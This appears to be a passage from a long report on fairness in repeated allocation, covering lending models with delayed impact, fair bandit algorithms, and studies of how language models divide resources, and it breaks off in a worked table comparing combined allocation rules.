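In Jabbari and Wang's example, a default costs the bank 1.1 times what a repayment earns, and it lowers a borrower's score by as much as a repayment raises it. The bank breaks even on borrowers who repay about 52% of the time, and lending to them raises their scores by only about 5% as much as lending to B raises B's. To keep the averages equal, the bank can lend to at most 5% of B, so it loses about 95% of its profit. With the earlier figures, where a repayment raises a score by 75 points, a default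 lowers it by 150, and a default costs four times what a repayment earns, the bank loses 60% of its profit.

The same conflict can arise when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose 99% of each group have almost no chance of repaying and only the remaining 1% differ as described. All the profit still comes from that 1% of B. But the conflict arises only if the permitted gap is extremely small. If a repayment adds 75 points, lending to 1% of a group can raise its average by at most 0.75 points, so a rule that allows a larger gap than that loses the lender almost no profit. The theorem is therefore a reason not to demand exact equality after one round, but it doesn't show that fairness between similar groups usually sacrifices much profit.

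Jabbari and Wang show that the price can be low over many rounds if the bank invests in people who are likely to improve. They call borrowers "investment candidates" if loans to them raise their scores on average but lose money at first. In the loan example, these people repay between 2/3 and 4/5 of the time. The bank lends to them and to its profitable customers in every round, and refuses everyone whose repayment rate is below 2/3. Recipients' scores tend to rise towards the maximum. The bank loses money on the investment candidates only until they become profitable, and that loss shrinks as a share of total profit as the rounds continue.

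Bad luck is the main difficulty, since a few defaults can push a promising borrower into the group the bank refuses. Jabbari and Wang deal with this in two ways, both of which require strong assumptions.

In the first version, the bank makes many loans to each person before it updates their score, so that luck averages out. The theorem also requires expected score changes to be positive whole numbers. With score gains of 75, losses of 150 and 100 rounds, it requires about 5,200 loans per person between updates, which is far more than anyone takes out.

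In the second, the bank updates scores after every loan and stops lending to anyone who defaults once. The theorem requires defaults to be very rare from the start and each success to cut the chance of a default by at least two-thirds. On a 100-point scale, if B is ahead by 10 points among the people the bank may lend to, everyone the bank invests in must have a default chance well below 10%. That excludes every investment candidate in the loan example, because they all default at least 20% of the time.

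The simulated results are more encouraging than these conditions suggest. In a population of 1 million over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than maximising immediate profit or limiting the gap in each round. It did so even though the simulation did not meet the assumption about how quickly defaults become rarer. However, the baseline settings in the paper's appendix contradict another assumption. In those settings, a default costs the bank only as much as a repayment earns, but it lowers the borrower's score seven times as much as a repayment raises it. Some loans therefore profit the bank but harm the borrower, which the model is supposed to rule out.

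Jabbari and Wang used real credit scores only in the single-round test. In that test, the loss from limiting the gap fell to zero once the permitted gap was wide enough, though it had to be wider with the real data than with the artificial data. They have no evidence from real data that investing closes gaps over time.

Investing also leaves out the people with the lowest scores. In the loan example, 70% of A and 20% of B would never get a loan. The guarantees apply only if the permitted gap is wide enough to allow for the differences that remain because these people are left out. Excluding them may be reasonable for loans, which can harm people who can't repay, but it would be a poor policy for food or medical care, where those in the worst condition often have the strongest claim.

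### Equal conditions and equal shares

Jabbari and Wang's rule compares people's conditions, while per-step equality and cumulative equity compare what people receive. These two kinds of comparison can require different allocations. Suppose a tutor has 20 hours for two pupils with test scores of 50 and 60, and each hour adds one point. Ten hours each gives final scores of 60 and 70, which leaves the gap at 10 points. Giving the weaker pupil 15 hours and the stronger pupil 5 brings both to 65. If the stronger pupil gained two points an hour instead, equal hours would double the gap to 20 points.

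An allocator can also equalise conditions without helping anyone, as when the young in Unequal City become as miserable as the old. Similarly, the bank in Jabbari and Wang's single-round example refuses reliable borrowers in B, which does nothing for A. A commitment to equal conditions should therefore also limit how much benefit the allocator may withhold.

An allocator may care about both recipients' conditions and their shares. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) treats these as separate requirements, called qualification parity and benefit fairness, and trains lending policies with and without benefit fairness. A third possibility is to compare how easily people can improve their own position. Gohar and colleagues describe a standard called equal improvability, which requires that the same proportion of refused applicants in each group could qualify with limited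 effort.

These standards usually compare groups, so, like return parity, they can hide large differences between a group's members. In the loan example, people with a 70% chance of repaying gain 7.5 points on average, but three in ten of them lose 150 points.

### If the model of how recipients change is wrong

A policy based on delayed impact can fail badly if its predictions are wrong. The table shows how A's average score would change if a default lowered a borrower's score by more or fewer points than the bank assumed, with everything else unchanged.

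| Points lost in a default | Lend to 10% of A | Lend to 30% of A | Lend to 60% of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +6.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| 150 | +5.25 | +6.75 | −4.5 |
| 300 | +3.75 | −3.75 | −37.5 |

The policy that seemed best for group A would make the group decline if each default lowered a score by 300 points. If the drop were 75 points, the equal-rate policy that seemed harmful would do as well as any other.

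The result also depends on the assumption that refusals leave scores unchanged. If each refusal lowered a person's score by 10 points on average, the profit-maximising bank would lower A's average by 3.75 points instead of raising it by 5.25, because it refuses 90% of the group. People may also stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare, as Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. A bank that looked only at current applicants could then miss some of the people it had treated worst.

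Recipients can also change their behaviour because they know the policy. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that most of this research assumes fixed rules for how the population changes, whatever policy the allocator adopts. That assumption fails if, for example, loan applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

A bank may not notice such errors, because it only learns whether someone will repay if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tests this in a lending simulation. Algorithms designed to be fair behaved much like one that ignored fairness and failed to correct unfairness in the population as a whole. A method designed to handle the missing outcomes did as well on fairness as one that had access to them.

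More simulation can't solve the problem alone because, as *FairSense* (2025) notes, the results are only as valid as the model of the environment. Simulations can still show which assumptions matter most, as the table does for the cost of a default, so that the allocator knows what to measure first.

The charity can keep a promise of equal numbers of parcels even when it is mistaken about what the parcels do. If an allocator promises equal conditions, though, such a mistake can make it break the promise even when it follows its policy exactly. It therefore has to keep measuring how people are doing, including those it turned away.

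## Can the agent be fair while it is still learning who benefits?

An allocator often starts without knowing how much its resource will benefit each recipient, and can find out only by serving them. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and playing one reveals nothing about the others. Here each recipient is a machine, and the average benefit of serving them is the unknown payout. At each step, the allocator serves one recipient and observes the benefit to that recipient only.

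The allocator must divide its decisions between exploring (serving people to learn about them) and exploiting (serving whoever seems to benefit most). Either can give someone less than they merit. Suppose the charity has delivered to household A many times and estimates that a parcel does 0.70 units of good there, give or take 0.02. It has delivered to B only a few times, so its estimate of 0.50 could be off by 0.30. Under a standard method, the upper confidence bound rule, the charity serves the household with the highest plausible benefit, which is B, at 0.80 against 0.72. If B's true benefit is 0.50, the charity has favoured the household that gains less. But if the charity always served the household with the higher estimate, B would never get another parcel, even if its early results were just unlucky.

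Exploration can help people whom an allocator would otherwise overlook. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Li and colleagues tested an upper confidence bound method on 88,666 job applications. The method more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview, and the quality of the selected applicants also rose. A method that learned only from past records improved hiring rates too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

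### Never favour a worse recipient

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule now known as meritocratic fairness. The allocator may give one recipient a higher chance of being chosen than another only if the first has the higher average benefit. This applies at every step, including the earliest, and the probability that the allocator breaks the rule at any point in the run must be at most a small δ.

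An allocator that knew every average could obey the rule at no cost by always serving the best recipient. One that is still learning has to give equal chances until it has evidence for treating people differently. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, does this as follows:

1. Estimate each recipient's average benefit, with a confidence interval that very probably contains the true value.
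2. Link any two recipients whose intervals overlap.
3. Find the recipient whose interval reaches highest, and everyone connected to them by a chain of links.
4. Choose one member of the chain at random, with equal chances.
5. Permanently drop everyone outside the chain.

Suppose households A, B and C have estimated benefits of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.75, each give or take 0.10. Their intervals are 0.40–0.60, 0.52–0.72 and 0.65–0.85. A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, so all three households form one chain and get equal chances. The charity can already be confident that C benefits more than A, but B might benefit as much as either. B's chance must therefore equal both A's and C's, so A and C get the same chance.

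If the estimates don't change, C's interval stops overlapping the others when the margin of error falls below 0.065, and C gets every parcel from then on. With the algorithm's formula for the intervals and δ set at 5%, that takes about 2,600 parcels per household, or 7,800 in all. Until then, the charity loses an average of 0.127 units per parcel compared with always serving C.

For k recipients and T steps, Joseph and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order

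√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)).

With k recipients, a fair agent's average loss per step becomes small only after about k³ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about k steps for ordinary methods. That is 1,000 steps instead of 10 for 10 recipients, and a million instead of 100 for 100 recipients.

No algorithm that obeys the rule can avoid this cubic dependence. The proof uses recipients whose possible averages are only about 1/(3k) apart. Telling neighbouring averages apart takes about k² observations of a recipient. While every recipient has an equal chance of being chosen, it takes about k³ steps to observe one of them that many times.

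The delay can be much longer if the allocator has to learn which characteristics matter. Suppose applicants repay a loan only if they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and never having defaulted. The number of steps the allocator needs can then grow exponentially with the number of characteristics it considers.

The case for accepting such delays is that ordinary learning can mistreat many people even as the share of rounds in which it does so shrinks towards zero. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), counts applicants as mistreated if they are rejected in a round in which someone less qualified is hired.

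The follow-up also extends the method to several choices per step. The allocator accepts whole chains, starting with the highest, until it reaches one with more members than there are items left, and then draws lots within that chain. For example, with three parcels, a top chain of two households and a second chain of four, the top two households get one parcel each, and each of the other four has a 25% chance of getting the third.

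Still, the rule protects recipients less than it may seem to. It forbids favouring a worse recipient but doesn't require favouring a better one, so a daily draw with equal chances always satisfies it. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues point out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an allocator could even favour group A whenever A has the better candidate and toss a coin whenever B does. The rule also lets the charity give C every parcel once it is sure that C benefits even slightly more than B.

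### When a decision changes later choices

Jabbari and colleagues apply the same idea to Markov decision processes, in which actions affect later states. They compare actions by their long-run value instead of their immediate reward, because a rule based on immediate rewards would forbid an allocator from investing in anyone.

This rule makes learning far slower. Suppose a firm hires at every step from either a familiar or an unfamiliar group. To learn the long-run value of hiring from the unfamiliar group, it must do so 19 times in a row, and one hire from the familiar group takes it back to the start. Every state before the last gives a reward of 0.5, and the last gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the firm reaches the last state, it can't tell whether the two choices differ in value, so the rule requires it to choose each group with equal probability. A run of 19 then takes about a million steps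 on average, whereas an unrestricted firm could finish in 19. If the last state gives only 0.5, the firm must keep choosing between the groups with equal probability forever.

With k actions and n states, the delay in cases like this grows roughly as kⁿ. Letting the chances differ by a small amount doesn't solve the problem. A more useful relaxation lets the allocator favour a worse action if it is worse by no more than a set margin. Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, follows this rule. It acts at random in unfamiliar states until it has good estimates, then discards actions that seem worse than the best by more than the margin. It uses the remaining actions to earn rewards and to reach unfamiliar states.

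Fair-E³'s learning time grows exponentially with how far ahead the allocator looks, though no longer with the number of states. With two possible actions, the learning time includes a factor of about 1,000 if a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as one now, and about 10³⁰ if it counts for 0.99 as much. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some such exponential dependence is unavoidable, so even the relaxed rule is practical only for allocators that look a short way ahead. The rule also compares only the actions available at one moment. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether an allocator could keep a stronger promise across time without losing much performance.

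### A minimum share at all times

An allocator can instead promise each recipient a minimum share, whatever it learns about them. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020) require that after every step t, recipient i has been served at least

⌊rᵢt⌋ − α times,

where rᵢ is the guaranteed share, α is the tolerance, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a share of 0.2 and a tolerance of 1, a recipient gets at least 9 selections in the first 50 steps. Patil and colleagues also require each share to be less than 1/k, so an allocator can guarantee shares of 0.2 to at most four recipients.

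If someone has fallen further behind than the tolerance allows, the allocator serves whoever is furthest behind. Otherwise, any learning algorithm can choose whom to serve. The fairness guarantee holds in every run, not just on average, and it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm or require a known horizon.

Suppose A, B and C have true average benefits of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.75 per parcel, and each is guaranteed a fifth of the parcels. Once the charity knows that C benefits most, it gives C the remaining two-fifths as well. Every 100 parcels then produce an average of 67.4 units of benefit, compared with 75 if they all went to C, so the price of fairness is about 10%. Regret relative to always serving C grows in proportion to T.

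But the charity loses very little compared with one that knew the averages and kept the same promise, because the guaranteed deliveries already provide the information it needs. From about 24,000 parcels onwards, the expected loss from learning is less than 2 units in total under Patil and colleagues' bound, however long the programme lasts.

A larger tolerance reduces the benefit lost to the guarantee but delays the protection. With a guaranteed share of 5% and a tolerance of 1,000, the allocator can give a recipient nothing for the first 20,000 steps. The guarantee also counts every allocation since the start of the run, so it doesn't limit how long a recipient waits between allocations. If C got 60 of the first 100 parcels, the charity could give C nothing for the next 209 days without breaking a 20% guarantee with a tolerance of 1.

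### Shares in proportion to merit

A third approach sets recipients' chances in proportion to what they merit. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, have in mind websites that choose which songs, products or articles to show. An ordinary learning algorithm soon shows only the most popular album, even if others are almost as good. They propose that recipient i's chance of selection should be

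f(μᵢ)/(f(μ₁) + … + f(μₖ)),

where μᵢ is the recipient's average benefit and f is a merit function that the designer chooses. The choice makes a large difference.

| Merit function f(μ) | Chances (A–B–C) | Average benefit per parcel | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33%–33%–33% | 0.62 | 17% |
| μ | 27%–33%–40% | 0.64 | 15% |
| e^(4μ) | 19%–30%–51% | 0.66 | 12% |
| e^(10μ) | 6%–20%–74% | 0.71 | 6% |

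While the allocator is learning, recipients' chances of being served will differ from these targets. Wang and colleagues measure the difference by fairness regret, which is the absolute gap between each recipient's actual and target chance, summed over all recipients and steps. With the target in the second row, giving every recipient an equal chance adds about 0.14 per step, and always serving C adds about 1.2. Favouring A today and B tomorrow doesn't cancel out, because every gap counts as positive.

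Wang and colleagues' algorithms keep fairness regret to order L√(kT)/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The merit function f has a minimum value of m and a steepest rate of increase of L. The bound requires m to be positive and L to be finite. They prove that if either condition fails badly enough, there are cases in which fairness regret grows in proportion to T under any algorithm.

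Both conditions are needed because small errors could otherwise change the shares greatly. Two recipients with merits of 0.001 and 0.003 should get 25% and 75%, but errors of 0.002 could reverse those shares. With merits of 0.501 and 0.503, the same errors would barely change the shares. A very steep merit function creates a similar problem, since a tiny error in estimating a recipient's benefit could triple their merit.

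In a test with 14 recipients simulated from a biological data set, ordinary algorithms gave almost all selections to one recipient after 2 million steps, although another had only slightly less merit. Wang and colleagues' algorithms came much closer to the target shares. But they don't satisfy meritocratic fairness while learning, because they can temporarily give a recipient whose benefit they overestimate a higher chance of selection than one who would benefit more. Meritocratic fairness counts any such mistake as a violation, whereas fairness regret allows early mistakes but limits their total.

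An allocator can also apply one fairness rule to groups and another to the individuals within them. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) guarantees each group a minimum share and divides it among the members in proportion to merit. This is useful when there are too many recipients for individual minimums to mean much. With 1,000 recipients, each minimum would have to be below 0.1% of the total.

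### Choosing several recipients at once

Proportional shares may be impossible if the allocator serves several people at each step. If three people have merits of 8, 1 and 1 and there are two places, the first person would need a 160% chance of getting a place. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Sood, Jain and Gujar, 2024) discusses this problem and therefore proves its main result only for one place per step.

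It is also harder to judge each person's contribution if the allocator sees only the combined result. Suppose a charity pays two of three residents to spread news of a vaccination clinic. A and B would reach the same half of the town, so paying both reaches no more people than paying one. C would reach a different 30%. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) defines a person's merit as the average amount they add to the result when people join a team of the permitted size in random order.

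When A and B work together, whoever joins first adds 50 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each adds 25 on average. Either of them adds 50 when paired with C, and C always adds 30. Averaged over the two possible partners, the merits are 37.5 for A, 37.5 for B and 30 for C. A and B should each be on the team 71% of the time and C 57% of the time. If merit were what each person could reach alone, C's figure would be only 46%.

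To learn these values, the algorithm adds the chosen people one at a time in random order and records how much each one improves the result. It corrects for sampling some teams more often than others, and sometimes picks a team at random so that it keeps learning about all of them. Its fairness regret after T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), and Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate in this setting. Leaving out constants, the regret after a million steps is 10,000, compared with 1,000 at Wang and colleagues' rate of √T.

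In simulations, including one that chose 10 people from a Facebook network of 534, their method had lower fairness regret than an alternative that explored uniformly first and then fixed everyone's shares. The exact version took about 21 hours for 100 million steps with only 20 recipients. A faster approximation took about 80 seconds and did almost as well, but the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

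### When recipients change without being served

The methods of Patil, Wang and Sharma assume that recipients' average benefits stay fixed. Patients, however, can recover or relapse whether or not a clinic treats them. Researchers use the term "restless bandits" for problems in which recipients change like this. Policies that maximise total benefit in these problems can leave some patients with no treatment at all.

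Sood and colleagues model each patient as being in either good or poor condition. If a patient in poor condition recovers with probability p at each step, and one in good condition relapses with probability q, the patient is in good condition p/(p + q) of the time in the long run. Treatment changes p and q. The patient's measured benefit is this fraction if the clinic always treats them, minus the fraction if it never does.

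Suppose there are three patients, and the clinic uses the merit function from Sood and colleagues' experiments, e^(3μ), where μ is the measured benefit.

| Patient | In good condition if always treated | In good condition if never treated | Measured benefit | Chance of treatment at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 0.35 | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 89% | 0.01 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 26% |

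The clinic has to learn how patients change both with and without treatment. Sood and colleagues prove that when the clinic treats one patient per step, fairness regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. Each episode is a long block of steps under one set of chances. In their simulations, treating more patients per step did not always help, partly because the clinic then saw less of what happened without treatment.

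Other rules for restless bandits guarantee everyone either a minimum chance of being chosen at each step or a turn within every fixed period. Guaranteeing a turn limits waiting times, which Patil and colleagues' guarantee does not. Most of these methods assume that the allocator already knows how patients change.

### Merit, equality and need

Meritocratic fairness resembles per-step equality at first, because everyone has equal chances until the evidence separates them. After that, one recipient can end up getting everything. Proportional merit also sets the chances at each step, but makes them unequal by design. It doesn't correct for luck either, so actual totals drift around their expected values, as they do with a daily coin toss.

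Minimum shares are closer to cumulative equity, because the allocator keeps a record and serves people who have fallen behind. They set a minimum for each person's total without making the totals equal. In the example with guaranteed shares of 0.2, C still receives 40 more parcels than each of the others for every 100 delivered. If the charity raised the guaranteed shares towards a third each, the gap would shrink and the price of fairness would approach 17%.

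In all these models, merit means the benefit that an allocation produces, which a welfare-maximising allocator already needs to learn. It is closest to capacity to benefit, and it can conflict with need. In the table of patients, patient 3 is in the worst condition without treatment, so a need-based rule would put them first. A merit-based rule puts patient 1 first, and a rule of equal chances would give all three patients the same chance. A clinic that wanted to protect patient 3 could guarantee a minimum share, but it would have to justify that share on other grounds, because it cannot work out how much a very sick patient is owed from what it learns about benefits.

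The measure of benefit can also be wrong. In the follow-up to their first paper, Joseph and colleagues assume observed results reflect people's true quality, and say their rule doesn't promise to correct past inequities or biased data. If a lender's records understate how often one group repays, more data of the same kind will only make the lender more confident in treating that group worse.

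## What do language-model agents do when they allocate repeatedly?

Unlike the learning allocators in the last section, which follow explicit formulas, a large language model can choose recipients based on instructions in ordinary language. Most tests of this involve a single decision. The main exception is *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 20 models over about 100 rounds of allocation.

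### Sharing out work in a simulated town

Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned maths problems and research questions to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of very unequal ability. Workers earned a commission for every assignment, whether or not they got it right, so the number of assignments served as a measure of income. If a worker failed, the mayor could give the task to another. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks each, grouping the tasks so that the same workers tended to do well throughout a sequence. Sharing the work equally therefore always meant giving some tasks to workers who were less likely to solve them.

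The score was

(1 − Gini) × return on investment,

where the Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of assignments and the return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. If a mayor shares the work equally among k of the 12 workers and gives the others nothing, the first factor is k/12.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with fewest assignments so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
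| Workers with the highest return so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (most equal model) | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort (lowest score) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, probably because the researchers averaged each figure over the 63 sequences.

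Every model shared the work less equally than random choice would. The models' equality scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, which is what a mayor would get by dividing the work evenly among five to eight workers and ignoring the others. Random choice scores 0.82 rather than 1 because each worker gets only about eight assignments on average, so some get noticeably more than others by chance.

Fifteen of the 20 models also had a lower overall score than random choice. The rule of serving whoever had least so far outscored them all, but so did the rule that gave nearly everything to a few high-return workers. Because the score multiplies equality by return, a high return can make up for leaving most workers with almost nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an allocator is fair.

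Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, putting total output ahead of equality. The results only partly support this, because the models weren't especially efficient either. Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model, achieved 57% of the return produced by the rule that favoured high-return workers.

Some of the inequality seems to have come from first impressions. At the start, the mayor saw each worker's scores on standard tests but not what the worker cost to run. Grok 4's assignments correlated strongly with those scores (0.88) and only weakly with the workers' actual returns (0.26). For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A model that keeps choosing workers with high test scores makes the allocation less equal without gaining much output.

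### Shorter answers and threats

Models usually wrote out some reasoning before choosing a worker. When the researchers asked nine of them to explain their choices very briefly, all nine shared the work less equally. When limited to one short sentence, eight of the nine shared it less equally than they did with no limit. Kimi K2's equality score, for example, fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

Shi and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards efficiency, but the return rose in only five of the nine models under the one-sentence limit. Hunyuan-TurboS became much less equal (from 0.45 to 0.26) and also less efficient (from 69 to 47). A charity that shortened a model's answers to save money might therefore get a more unequal allocation without any gain in efficiency.

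The researchers also tested ten models under four kinds of pressure, each added to the instructions. One warned the mayor of dismissal for being unfair, and another said that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. These two each raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by six or seven points. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score changed most, rising from 0.48 to 0.70 under the threat. The other two were gentler, appealing to justice and to the team's shared values, and raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03.

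The threat and the promised reward both began with "You must be fair", and the gentler versions contained no such order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the consequences. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments, but a simpler explanation is that the models may have been following the order. Even under pressure, no model shared the work as equally as random choice.

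### What the test can't show

The researchers didn't give the models a fairness commitment, so no model broke one. They asked the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", which many different divisions could satisfy. The test therefore shows what the models did by default, not whether they could follow a stated rule for 100 rounds.

The test also provides little evidence about memory. The researchers showed each model only the last three turns of the exchange to keep the input short, but the feedback after every assignment listed each worker's total assignments and success rate, along with the current Gini coefficient. Because the surrounding program kept this record, a model could have picked the worker with the fewest assignments by finding the lowest number in a table. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the inequality, but the test doesn't show whether a model could keep such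 a record itself.

The results provide little evidence about welfare, because the workers were programs with no use for a commission, and none was needier than another. The score also does not depend on the order in which the mayor chose workers.

The models came from nine developers:

- OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5
- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1
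- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro
- DeepSeek: V3, V3.1 and R1
- Alibaba: Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max
- Others: Grok 4 (xAI), Kimi K2 (Moonshot), Hunyuan-TurboS (Tencent) and GLM-4.5 (Zhipu)

Newer models have superseded all of these, and there seems to be no published test of repeated allocation by the models of late 2026. More capable models don't necessarily share more equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came 19th and 20th in this test, though they were at or near the top of a popular chatbot ranking at the time of this test.

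### Evidence from single decisions

Experiments with single decisions give a better idea of the kinds of equality that models tend to produce. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the possible kinds with three items, worth 45, 20 and 35 to person A and 35, 40 and 25 to person B.

| A gets | B gets | Benefit (A–B) | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
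| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35–35 | Equal benefit |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45–40 | No envy |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45–65 | Highest minimum |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80–40 | Highest sum |

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire and compared their answers with the original respondents'. People often chose the division that made benefits as equal as possible. The models rarely did so unless that division was also envy-free, and they tolerated large inequalities. When they were instead given a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the equal one. At least those two models may differ from people partly because they have trouble finding an equal division, rather than because they prefer an unequal one.

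*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to divide items "fairly" in tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with 15 items and five people. The researchers measured how close each division came to EF1. A result of 35% means that somebody valued their own bundle at only 35% of another person's, even without the item they valued most in that other bundle.

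On average, GPT-4o and Claude satisfied EF1 about 35% of the time and Gemini 17%, while all three achieved 92 to 94% of the highest possible total benefit. Choosing the division with the highest product of benefits would have satisfied EF1 every time and achieved 86% of that total. Compared with that rule, the models produced slightly more total benefit but much less equal divisions. They also had to answer without writing any reasoning, which may have made their divisions less equal, as it did in the simulated town.

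Cookson and colleagues then stated the goal more precisely by defining EF1 and asking for it. This helped somewhat, but the models still departed from EF1 when it conflicted more with total benefit. When the researchers presented EF1 as a pure maths problem, with no mention of fairness or of sharing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer did this, but Claude still did. This is useful evidence for anyone writing instructions, although the models date from 2024 and their successors are much better at mathematics.

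*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients rather than allocators. Each model imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged its own share, answering the same questions in the same order as 150 people had in an earlier study. Models agreed with the matching person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4.

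The models were stricter than people about which shares they accepted. People accepted shares that met only a looser standard, such as EF1 or the maximin share, about half the time. Most models accepted them much less often, and the most advanced almost never did. The models nearly always accepted envy-free shares. When they could swap bundles with another recipient, they made swaps that benefited both sides in over 80% of cases, compared with under half for people. Unlike some of the people, most models never made a swap that helped someone else but left themselves worse off.

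This strictness could cause problems if households used models to negotiate for them. When two households alternate parcels, one is a parcel behind half the time, and a model might reject a gap that the household itself would tolerate. But Han and colleagues tested only separate divisions, and their pirates did not differ in need, merit or past treatment.

### Names and reasons for need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, allocate money according to need. The models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests were identical apart from names that suggested different races or genders, the typical model split the money equally every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split it equally in only about a third of the cases that varied race.

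When the people's stories also differed, equal splits almost disappeared in the cases that varied race, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk balanced the names and stories across many prompts so the effect of each could still be measured. The models may have recognised the identical requests as a test of bias, or they may have applied equal treatment where nothing else distinguished the requests.

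A gap of $121 is small in one decision, but if it always favoured the same group, it would add up to $12,100 after 100 decisions. Lukk's test does not show whether a model's bias would stay constant over a long sequence.

The reason for someone's need mattered much more than their name. People who blamed outside causes, such as being laid off, got $469 more on average than people whose own choices had led to the problem. The second group got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking, who had taken no steps to address it. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who had taken such steps, such as starting treatment, got $795 more than those who had not.

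Surveys find similar attitudes among people. Weighing blame is different from allocating by need, because a tenant who lost a job through drinking may be as close to eviction as one who was laid off. A charity that wants a model to allocate by need alone would have to tell it to ignore blame, and then check that it did.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' guidance leaves much of this open. A list of principles from Anthropic (2023) includes choosing the response that most respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". This principle is for comparing possible responses to a single request. It could support equal treatment in each decision, but it doesn't specify a period over which to assess fairness, a record of past decisions or a measure of what people receive.

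Anthropic has since moved from listing principles towards explaining the reasons behind them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. This doesn't settle whether a model should equalise chances at every step, equalise totals or allocate by need.

The constitution also describes when clear rules work better. Rules make violations easier to identify, and they suit cases where errors are serious enough that predictability is critical, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Repeated allocation often meets these conditions, because each recipient has a reason to argue for an exception and an outsider can't easily tell whether a hundred separate judgments were fair as a whole.

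Askell and colleagues also want Claude to give weight to instructions from the organisations that deploy it. A charity can therefore supply the missing rule by naming the recipients, the measure and the period, and can show the model an up-to-date record before each decision. If the rule is as simple as serving whoever has received least, a few lines of code can choose the recipient, and the charity can use the model for work that needs language, such as reading the households' requests.

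## Can the rules be combined, and may the agent change them midway?

A charity that writes its own rule may want to reach the hungriest household and also keep totals close. Suppose it has one parcel of cooked food a day for households A and B, and can see how many kilograms of food each is short of that day. It could combine the two aims in several ways:

- Minimum first: if a household is short by 8 kg or more, serve it (or the worse off, if both are). Otherwise, serve whoever has received fewer parcels.
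- Weighted score: give each household a score equal to its shortfall minus 2 for every parcel it has received so far, and serve the higher score.
- Capped gap: serve the household with the larger shortfall, unless that would take the running gap above 2 parcels. In that case, serve the other.

Ties go to the household with the larger shortfall. Each parcel covers the whole shortfall of the household that gets it, leftovers spoil, and shortfalls start afresh every morning.

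| Day | Shortfall in kg (A–B) | Minimum first | Weighted score | Capped gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–3 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 6–2 | B | A | A |
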